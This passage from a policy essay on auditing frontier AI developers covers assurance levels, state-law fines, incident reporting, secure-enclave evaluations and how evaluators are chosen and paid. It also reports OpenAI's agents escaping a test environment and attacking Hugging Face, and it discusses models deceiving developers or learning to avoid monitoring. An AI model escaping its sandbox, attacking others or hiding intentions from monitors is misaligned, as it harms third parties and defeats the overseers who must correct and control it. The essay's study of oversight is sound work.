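| AAL-4 | Surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and hardware checks, continuously | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

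Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That is a reasonable place to start and would catch many honest mistakes, but it wouldn't reliably catch a developer determined to deceive its auditors. At AAL-1, the chance of catching a developer that lies carefully is close to zero, so almost no fine would deter it.

Cost is a minor obstacle for the leading companies because a few million dollars a year is little compared with a $100 million gain from hiding a result. It is harder to solve the technical problems, such as proving how a company used all its computing power, and to persuade developers to give outsiders this much access.

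At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. If the developer ran 100 tests and falsified the results of five, an auditor who repeats ten at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one of those five. If the developer falsified only one, the chance falls to 10%, and the fine has to be nine times the gain to deter this. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread dishonesty than a single crucial lie. Auditors should always repeat the tests that the release decision depended on and sample the rest.

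A developer can also refuse to hand over evidence. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should assume the worst if a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors may do when they can't get the records they need. This could partly make up for the public's tendency to trust silence too much. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewarding whistleblowers who reveal theft or computing power the company hasn't accounted for.

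#### METR's assurance checklist

METR tried a simpler approach in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, giving OpenAI a checklist of facts that could make the test results misleading. METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident in its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning.

METR used the same approach later that year for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model designed for programming. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed the abilities METR was testing and hadn't directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. It also said it had shared any tools or techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and didn't verify them independently.

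The checklist can't detect a lie, but it makes lying riskier. Without it, a developer that knows a better way to elicit the model's abilities can say nothing. Once an evaluator asks directly, the developer has to reveal the technique, refuse to answer, or make a false statement that an employee could later expose. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and doesn't limit this to public statements. A false answer to an evaluator might therefore break the law, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

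In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, a version of the model without guardrails, and information about internal incidents. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared cases of overt misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse misbehavior. But METR said an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether later models have improved or have only learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

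### Duties and fines at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in the three state laws apply to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary.

| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
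|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The Code calls for external evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
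| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No required annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models could be large enough to deter concealment. For a developer with €50 billion in annual revenue, it is €1.5 billion. If hiding a result would gain this developer €100 million if undetected, and nothing otherwise, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection was at least 6.25%. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and its power to impose them is only a few months old, so developers may reasonably expect to pay much less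 than the maximum.

Under the state laws, a first fine of $1 million deters a company from hiding a result to gain $100 million only if the chance of detection is more than 99%. With a $3 million fine, the chance must still be more than 97%. The fines are small even for the smallest companies that count as large developers, which take in almost $10 million a week. If such a company could avoid losing a week's revenue by hiding a result, a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection was about 91% or more.

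A state could seek several fines for one cover-up that involved several false documents or missed reports. At a 50% chance of detection, fines would have to total $100 million to deter a $100 million gain. That would take 100 violations in California, or 34 in New York or Illinois if every violation after the first counted as a subsequent violation.

Lawmakers considered larger penalties. SB 53's maximum fine had been $10 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists its reduction among several changes that narrowed the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts SB 53 with an earlier bill that would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For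 a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the first fine could have been $100 million, enough to deter a $100 million gain at a 50% chance of detection.

The prospect of losing customers can also deter a developer from lying. If exposure would cost it $400 million in profits from lost customers, a 20% chance of exposure would deter it from lying to gain $100 million, even without a fine. A state law could then work mainly by making exposure more likely. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish and keep the redacted passages for five years, so an investigator could find them later. But it exempts incident reports and assessments of internal models from the state's public records law, so the state may learn about a problem without customers finding out, leaving the developer's reputation unharmed.

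New York may get better at detecting violations. Its law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department could use these powers to demand more detailed reports, which might encourage honesty more than a modest increase in fines would.

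#### What developers don't have to report

Fines cannot deter a developer from concealing an incident it has no legal duty to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under any of the three state laws, even if all of them had been in force. The laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

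OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, but it isn't clear that they deceived OpenAI in the legal sense or that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Answering those questions would take the kind of information an incident report should provide. Even when California requires a report, it asks for little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

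Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events and safety failures even if nobody was hurt, and that officials have powers to investigate further. They warn that if only a risk assessment triggers a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, developers will have a reason to do them badly or skip them. Regular reports on internal models, with minimum requirements, would reduce that incentive.

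SB 53 creates a similar problem. It fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so a developer can avoid the fine by promising less. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require a particular number of tests or define what result should stop a release.

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual audit. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any failures and assess the developer's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

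An annual audit should raise the chance of detecting missing documents and unreported incidents. It will do less to expose a false safety claim if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own procedures. It is also predictable, so the developer can prepare for it. The state could keep the annual audit but also have the auditor repeat a random selection of safety tests at short notice.

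It is unclear who will be able to audit AI developers. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the state's audit law depends on a profession that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law, under which the companies it covers will hire their own auditors. The audits begin in 2028, which leaves a year after the law takes effect to train auditors and agree on what they should check.

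## Escrow and confidential computation

Developers rarely hand over their models, and evaluators don't want to hand over test questions that a developer could train on. Escrow can get around this by placing secrets or money with a neutral party or device that releases them only on agreed conditions. In an escrow evaluation, each side gives its secret to the neutral party, which runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

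### Two secrets at once

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which developers and evaluators each need something that the other wants to keep private. Developers guard their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Evaluators guard their questions because developers could train on them and because some contain dangerous information.

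Some developers promise certain customers that their servers will keep no record of requests. Evaluators usually have to send their questions through the same servers, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that a developer kept it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

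Test questions can leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined.

### An escrow evaluation step by step

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions and wants to know how often a secret model complies with dangerous requests.

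1. Both sides commit to their inputs. The developer publishes a hash of its model and the evaluator publishes a hash of its questions. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file.
2. They agree on the program that will run the test, what it will output and who will receive the output.
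3. Each side encrypts its input and sends it to the neutral party, which checks it against the published hash and runs the program.
4. The neutral party releases the agreed output.
5. It deletes the inputs.

The commitments stop either side from changing its input after learning something about the other's. The limit on the output stops the program from leaking a secret. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while even a small model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, is 32 billion bits. Many tests, however, must output more than a single score, because someone has to read the model's answers to grade them.

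The simplest neutral party is an organization that both sides trust. It needs no new technology, and its staff can investigate a strange result. But outsiders must trust its claim that it ran the test properly and deleted the files. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to protect a test.

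### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a cheap method that needs no intermediary during the test. Experts on a dangerous subject write questions with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, and hash the answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, keeps those on which enough experts' hashed answers agree, and publishes them with the hashes. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the model's answers and count the matches, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't read them from the published list.

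An attacker can still guess answers and hash them until one matches. Bricman therefore suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take a week on one core, though only 100 minutes on 100 cores. Guessing a yes-or-no answer would take at most two minutes. An attacker can speed up the search by using a language model to pick the most likely answers to try first.

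Hashing protects the answers but leaves the questions public. As Bricman acknowledges, it also can't make the tested party answer honestly, so a developer that wants a low score can submit wrong answers. The method suits a developer that wants to learn about its own model but gives outsiders little reason to believe the result.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it ran while hiding the data. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign hashes of the software loaded in the enclave, producing an attestation. It also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

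A hash is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know what software it stands for. The usual solution is to publish source code that produces an identical file, and therefore an identical hash, whoever builds it. Each side compares the hashes before sending any secrets.

Developers may also want to hide parts of the code that runs their models. Trask and colleagues would let them black out those parts, as long as the enclave confirms that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

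Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured what an enclave costs. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a publicly downloadable model with 8 billion weights. The prices below are per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the accuracy figures are from a general-knowledge test.

| Setup | Price | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
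|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same cores without one, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. Using an ordinary processor instead of the graphics chip that AI models normally run on multiplied the cost by about 22 again, making the test about 48 times as expensive overall. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

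Newer graphics chips have built-in enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues think could cut the overhead to about fivefold. NVIDIA reports a slowdown of less than 5% on its H100 chip. Trask and colleagues cite that figure but didn't measure it in their own test.

### Tests with real developers

Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute tried an enclave in 2024 with the help of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for computing on other people's secret data. Google used PySyft in August 2026 for tests with two outside evaluators, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI. AVERI is a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and it used questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

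| Test | Model | Questions | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the British institute, 2024 | GPT-2, with at most 1.5 billion weights, in place of a secret model | 5 rows of a public biology dataset | H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud |
| Google and AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size unpublished | Unused questions from MLCommons's private collection | One H100 in Google's cloud |
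| Google and the Singapore institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private questions about harmful content in Singapore | Enclave in Google's cloud |

The 2024 test had no real secrets to protect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the code and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

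In the 2026 tests, both sides had confidential material to protect. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) note in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google already had contracts and no-logging rules to keep outsiders' questions confidential. The enclave let evaluators rely less on those promises.

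The chip gives a rough idea of the model's size, since an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 40 billion weights at the common size of two bytes each. Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond trillions of weights. A model with one trillion would need at least 25 such chips, and the enclave would have to protect the traffic between them, which they name as the next step. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of that traffic could leak information about the model.

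Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 for OpenMined's work on enclaves and PySyft. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

#### Who the evaluators still had to trust

An enclave protects its users from the cloud provider as long as the provider and the chip maker don't collude. In Google's tests, the cloud provider was also the company being evaluated. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, admit three further gaps. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that others could inspect, so AVERI accepted it without inspecting it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the system software to check its hash. A Google service signed and verified the attestation.

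The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google, though Google would have needed to tamper with a system rather than just keep a log. The last two gaps seem fixable. The enclave could run in a cloud that neither side owns, as it did in 2024, and each side could check the chip maker's signature itself.

The chip maker is harder to replace. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, which makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If three kinds of chip each have an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three are flawed, and that someone could fake every result, is about 0.01%. But the chance that at least one exposes the model or the questions is about 14%. A developer worried about theft would therefore want fewer kinds of chip than a customer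 worried about fraud.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run a test, and prove that the model with that hash gave the test answers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

The main drawback of such proofs is the computation they require. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the test, for example, the proof for a one-hour test would take about six weeks.

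The proofs also protect only the developer's privacy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two 2024 proposals for auditing AI with zero-knowledge proofs let the developer see the whole audit. The developer could commit to its model before seeing the questions so that it can't train that model on them, but the evaluator would then need new questions for the next model. At $50 a question, replacing 1,000 questions would cost $50,000 per test, which is affordable for a major release but not for every update.

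A developer can also choose which facts to prove. It might prove that its model refused 99% of one set of requests and offer no proof about another set. Proving that a model can do something may itself help competitors by showing that it is possible.

### Buying information inside an enclave

Enclaves may also offer a way around Arrow's paradox, which is that a buyer can't inspect information without acquiring it. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that each side send an AI agent into an enclave to bargain. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent the secret. If the agents agree on a price, the enclave releases the secret and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

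Suppose a secret is worth $10 million if the two sides trade, and $4 million to the seller if they don't. Without an enclave, the buyer could take the secret and pay nothing, so the seller keeps it. With an enclave, the agents set a price of $7 million, which splits the extra $6 million equally between the two sides. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the enclave is secure enough and the agents are reliable, the seller reveals everything and both sides gain.

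This could prevent the adverse selection that can stop developers from selling access to their test records. In the earlier example, the findings were worth 1.5 times what sharing them cost the developer, but there was no deal because the funder couldn't see how severe the findings were. If the funder's agent could read the records first, the funder could pay 1.25 times the developer's cost, and both sides would gain no matter what the records contained. The enclave would still need a way to check that the developer had included all its records.

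Real agents make mistakes, so the buyer should cap what its agent can spend. In one of the paper's examples, where the most valuable secret is worth 1, the cap raises the pricing error a buyer can tolerate from 0.4 to 0.6.

The paper also works out how valuable a secret can be before someone is tempted to steal it. Suppose several operators each run an enclave and hold part of an encrypted secret, and any k of them could put it together. If k operators collude, they share the secret's value equally. Each has an independent probability p of exposing the plot, and if anyone does, each pays a penalty C. Stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

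k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

With three colluders, a penalty of $10 million and a 50% chance of detecting each colluder, the limit is $210 million. If the chance of detection falls to 20%, the limit falls to about $29 million. At that rate, protecting a model worth $10 billion would take a penalty of about $3.5 billion. A set of test records is worth far less than the model, so it is much easier to protect this way.

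### Sealed reports

An escrow agent can hold a finished report as well as a model. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) analyzes this idea. For example, someone who has been harassed may fear being the first to complain. She can give her complaint to an escrow agent, who passes it on only if somebody else accuses the same person.

An evaluator that fears losing its access is in a similar position. Suppose five evaluators test a model with a real flaw, and each has a 50% chance of finding it. If each evaluator that finds the flaw has only a 10% chance of publishing alone, the public has a 23% chance of hearing about it. If every evaluator that finds the flaw files a report with the escrow agent, and the agent publishes as soon as two reports match, the chance rises to 81%.

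Requiring a match also reduces false alarms. If the model is harmless and each evaluator has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false report is 23%, but the chance of two or more is about 2%.

The method needs several evaluators who look for the same things. With two evaluators, the chance of a match in this example is 25%, and with one it is zero. Developers often assign different subjects to different evaluators, so many findings would never get a match. The agent could instead pass an unmatched report to a regulator after six months.

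An escrow agent could also publish a report without waiting for a second one. An evaluator could lodge its report with the agent before the developer reads it, and the agent could publish it when the developer releases the model. The developer then couldn't read bad findings and quietly withdraw, as companies could in METR's four-company pilot. The contract would have to provide for settling any redactions before publication, and set a latest publication date in case the developer uses the model only internally.

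A serious incident could also trigger disclosure. A developer would lodge its test results with an escrow agent before release, and the agent would open them if a regulator declared that such an incident had occurred. Publishing a hash of the results is cheaper, but it proves only that nobody has altered them since, and the developer could still refuse to show them. Like a duty to disclose, sealed records might discourage a developer from running a test that it expects to go badly.

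### Deposits

A developer can back a claim with a deposit that it forfeits if the claim proves false. Similarly, a builder can post a bond that pays the customer if the builder doesn't finish the job. A deposit deters lying as a fine does, but a neutral party already holds the money, and the amount doesn't depend on a legal maximum.

As with fines, if a lie would gain a developer $100 million and has a 20% chance of exposure, the deposit must be at least $500 million to deter it, assuming the developer keeps the gain even if caught. A deposit of that size is expensive even for an honest developer. If the money earns 4% a year in escrow and would earn 8% elsewhere, locking it up for two years costs about $40 million.

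Deposits are therefore best for claims that are easy to disprove. If the chance of exposure is 95%, a deposit of about $105 million is enough and costs the developer about $8 million over two years. One suitable claim could be "We tested the version that we released", because an arbitrator can compare the hashes of the two versions. A deposit wouldn't work well for "Our model is safe", because the two sides would argue about what it meant. Forfeited money could go to a fund for victims. It shouldn't go to the evaluator, who would then profit from finding fault.

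### What the sealed test leaves open

#### Whether customers get the same model

An attestation proves which file ran in the enclave, but the developer could release a different one. Google's tests had no step that tied the tested file to the public service. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public model in an enclave too. The enclave would load only a model whose hash matched the audited model's, and it would attach proof of the audit result to every answer. This is the most complete solution, but the developer would have to pay to run all its traffic through enclaves.

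An evaluator could instead send the same questions to the tested model and the public one and compare the answers. If both models run without randomness and would answer 5% of questions differently, 100 questions have a 99% chance of revealing a difference. But the evaluator can't send its secret questions to the public service without exposing them. Harmless questions wouldn't reveal that a developer had swapped in a more compliant model, because the developer could make it differ only on dangerous requests.

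Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A hash makes changes to the model itself easy to detect, since any change to the weights changes the hash. Changes to the tools, instructions and filters around the model go undetected unless the hash covers them too.

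#### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A test can run correctly in an enclave and still be weak. Using an enclave may even make good elicitation harder, because both sides have to approve the code in advance and skilled testers keep changing their methods as they learn. If each revision needed 27 minutes of discussion, as the 2024 test did, 50 revisions would take over 22 hours.

Keeping an evaluation secret from the developer also excludes the people who know the model best. After reading an outside evaluator's report on one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more if it had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, though the evaluators might have to rediscover things the developer already knows. The developer and evaluator could also develop methods together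 on practice questions, then use the enclave only for the secret ones.

#### Whether anyone acts on the result

The parties choose who receives the output, so they can withhold a bad score. *Double Blind Evals* describes Google's tests in detail and shows that the two sides could keep their secrets from each other. It gives no scores, so readers can't tell how often Gemini complied with harmful requests.

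Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave publish every result in a public log. This stops a developer from hiding a bad score after the test, but not from refusing to take part. The enclave's operator can also switch it off, but can't choose which results to block if it sees none of them before everyone else does. Publication alone won't stop a dangerous release, but a law or a large customer's contract could, by setting in advance the score at which the developer must delay the model.

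## How evaluators are chosen and paid

Secure hardware can stop an evaluator from altering a score, but not from choosing an easy test to please a client. That temptation is strongest when the developer under review chooses and pays its own evaluator, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Most companies hire their financial auditors this way, and AI developers will hire their auditors the same way under Illinois's audit law.

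### Why auditee-pays favors lenient findings

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep that developer as a client for five years, for a total of $2 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the developer by 30 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the evaluator at least $12 million to deter softening, and a small firm may not have that much to lose.

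A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a lenient evaluation even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five honest evaluators would score a model's risk on a 100-point scale. The correct score is 50, and their scores typically vary by 10 points. The lowest of the five scores will be about 38 on average. A developer that can sound out all five before signing a contract will hire the one who would give the lowest score. Paying the evaluators from a neutral fund wouldn't prevent this if the developer still chose among them.

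Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make this kind of shopping harder. They also propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators, and a nonprofit to audit the auditors, modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. These measures would help, but the developer would still be the client, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators.

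Evaluators can also depend on developers for other business. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, note that Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI and Cohere while ranking their models on its own leaderboard. To test whether this could distort rankings even when evaluators act in good faith, they used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for the experts at two such companies. Each stand-in wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same smaller model on each set of answers. Both stand-ins then judged the two trained models' answers to about 800 new questions.

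Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model only 49% of the time. Human experts may behave differently, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's rankings. But the experiment shows how a company that sells both training data and evaluations could favor its customers just by having consistent preferences.

Evaluation reports rarely explain how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, and only three, all written by developers, got any credit for explaining this.

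### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to get an annual audit from a private firm that the factory chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

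The experiment covered 473 factories. The economists picked 233 of them at random for a new scheme, which changed four things:

- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random 20% or so of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

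The other 240 factories kept the old system, and the economists had some of their pollution measured again for comparison. Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, 56% of the factories with a clean report were breaking the limit, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

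Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Factories in the new scheme also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, which makes sense because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

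The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeated measurements. But it shows that private firms that routinely falsified reports can become mostly honest when they stop depending on the companies they audit.

### From factories to AI developers

Factory auditors and AI evaluators have the same reason to be lenient, but Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. Random assignment still prevents a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator if three are qualified to test for a danger, but if only one is qualified, only the central payment and the repeated tests can help.

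Repeating a random selection of whole audits would also teach the payer very little, because with five developers each audited twice a year, repeating 20% of audits means only two repeats a year. It would be better to repeat 20% of the individual tests within every audit, as the Gujarat engineers did with measurements.

AI evaluations are harder to repeat than smoke measurements because two honest evaluators can get very different scores if one is better at eliciting the model's capabilities. An evaluator whose pay depends on matching a second team's results might also avoid unusual methods that could reveal more. The second team should therefore first try to reproduce the original result with the original method, then look separately for anything the first evaluator missed.

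Gujarat's factories also had to accept an audit, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could refuse any evaluator it considered too strict or too likely to leak secrets, and so regain control over who evaluates it. Random assignment therefore has to be required by law or by a binding contract. Even then, each developer has to trust every evaluator in the pool with its secrets, so the pool's security standards would have to satisfy the most cautious developer.

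Finally, the factories cut pollution because a regulator could punish them. More truthful AI evaluations would have less effect if nobody could use them to delay a release or fine the developer.

### Who else could pay

Changing who pays also changes what might bias the evaluator and who suffers from its mistakes.

| Who pays | What could bias the evaluator | Who bears the cost of a missed danger | Who bears the cost of a false alarm |
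|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under review | Hope of repeat business | Victims, and the evaluator if exposed | Developer |
| Industry levy | Pressure from the largest contributors | Victims | Developer |
| Government | Political pressure or fear of blame | Victims, and officials who lose their jobs | Developer and waiting customers |
| Insurer | Indifference to harm it doesn't cover | Insurer up to the policy limit, then victims | Developer, and the insurer if it loses the customer |
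| Charity | Funders' beliefs about AI | Victims, and the charity's reputation | Developer |

An industry levy comes closest to the central fund in Gujarat. It has to be compulsory, because a developer that provides half of a voluntary fund can threaten to withdraw. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A levy would spread the cost of evaluation across the industry, but most of the harm from a missed danger would still fall on the public. The levy's managers would therefore need another reason to care about accuracy, such as the publication of results from repeated tests.

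Government evaluators don't need repeat business from developers. But an official who approves a dangerous model may lose her job, while the benefits lost by delaying a safe one are hard to see, so she may be too cautious. A government that wants its AI industry to outpace rivals might instead pressure her to approve models too readily.

METR avoids the problem of fees by accepting no compensation for its evaluations. It still depends on developers for access, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also given it free use of their models. METR uses these models for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that ended the relationship would disrupt its other work too. METR could stop depending on developers' goodwill only if it had a right of access.

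### Paying evaluators unless they miss something

Paying evaluators only when they catch a developer behaving unsafely can fail, because good evaluators deter the behavior they are paid to catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a model of evolving behavior to compare this scheme with "vigilant incentives", which pay every evaluator but take the money back from any that miss something they should have caught.

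In the model, the government can't tell careful evaluators from careless ones. Being careful costs an evaluator 1 more than being careless. A careful evaluator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Developers see which kind they have before deciding whether to cut corners. The government's payment is 1.2, which gives the evaluators these average profits:

| What developers do | Careful, paid per catch | Careless, paid per catch | Careful, paid unless it misses | Careless, paid unless it misses |
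|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Act safely only if the evaluator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row matters most because it shows the case where a careful evaluator makes developers safer. If the government pays per catch, a careful evaluator has nothing to catch and loses 1, so evaluators become careless and developers cut corners. Under vigilant incentives, a careful evaluator earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing, because only the careful one keeps the payment.

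The −0.57 in the last row reflects the model's assumption that developers compete in pairs. When both are unsafe, the evaluator keeps its payment only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time.

Bova simulated 50 evaluators and 50 developers that tend to copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. When developers would cut corners even though society would be better off if they didn't, paying evaluators per catch had almost no effect in the long run. Under vigilant incentives, many evaluators became careful and developers became safer, but this isn't permanent. Once all developers are safe out of habit, a careless evaluator earns more than a careful one, so evaluators become less careful until some developers start cutting corners again.

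The results carry over only partly to advanced AI. The benefits were weaker with only ten developers, and there are fewer than ten leading AI developers. Having only ten evaluators made no difference. Bova also found that a government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behavior, but slowed companies down even when the risks were low. The slowdown matters less when most of the possible harm falls on outsiders, as in a catastrophe, because the harm from too much caution is then small by comparison.

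Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover what evaluators miss. Suppose it discovers only a share d of the misses. In the middle row, a careless evaluator then keeps its payment g with probability 1 − d, while a careful one always keeps it but spends 1 on being careful. The careful evaluator earns more on average only if g is greater than 1/d. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times the cost of being careful. For dangers that rarely cause visible harm, the government would have to look for misses itself, for example by paying a second team to test some of the same models.

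Bova adds that reputation can work like paying evaluators for each unsafe developer they catch. If evaluators win contracts mainly by exposing unsafe developers, those whose careful work keeps developers safe will have few such cases to build a reputation on.

### Paying for accuracy

Instead of rewarding good or bad news, a payer can reward evaluators for being right. A scoring rule does this by comparing a forecast with what happens. The quadratic score is

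1 − (outcome − forecast)²

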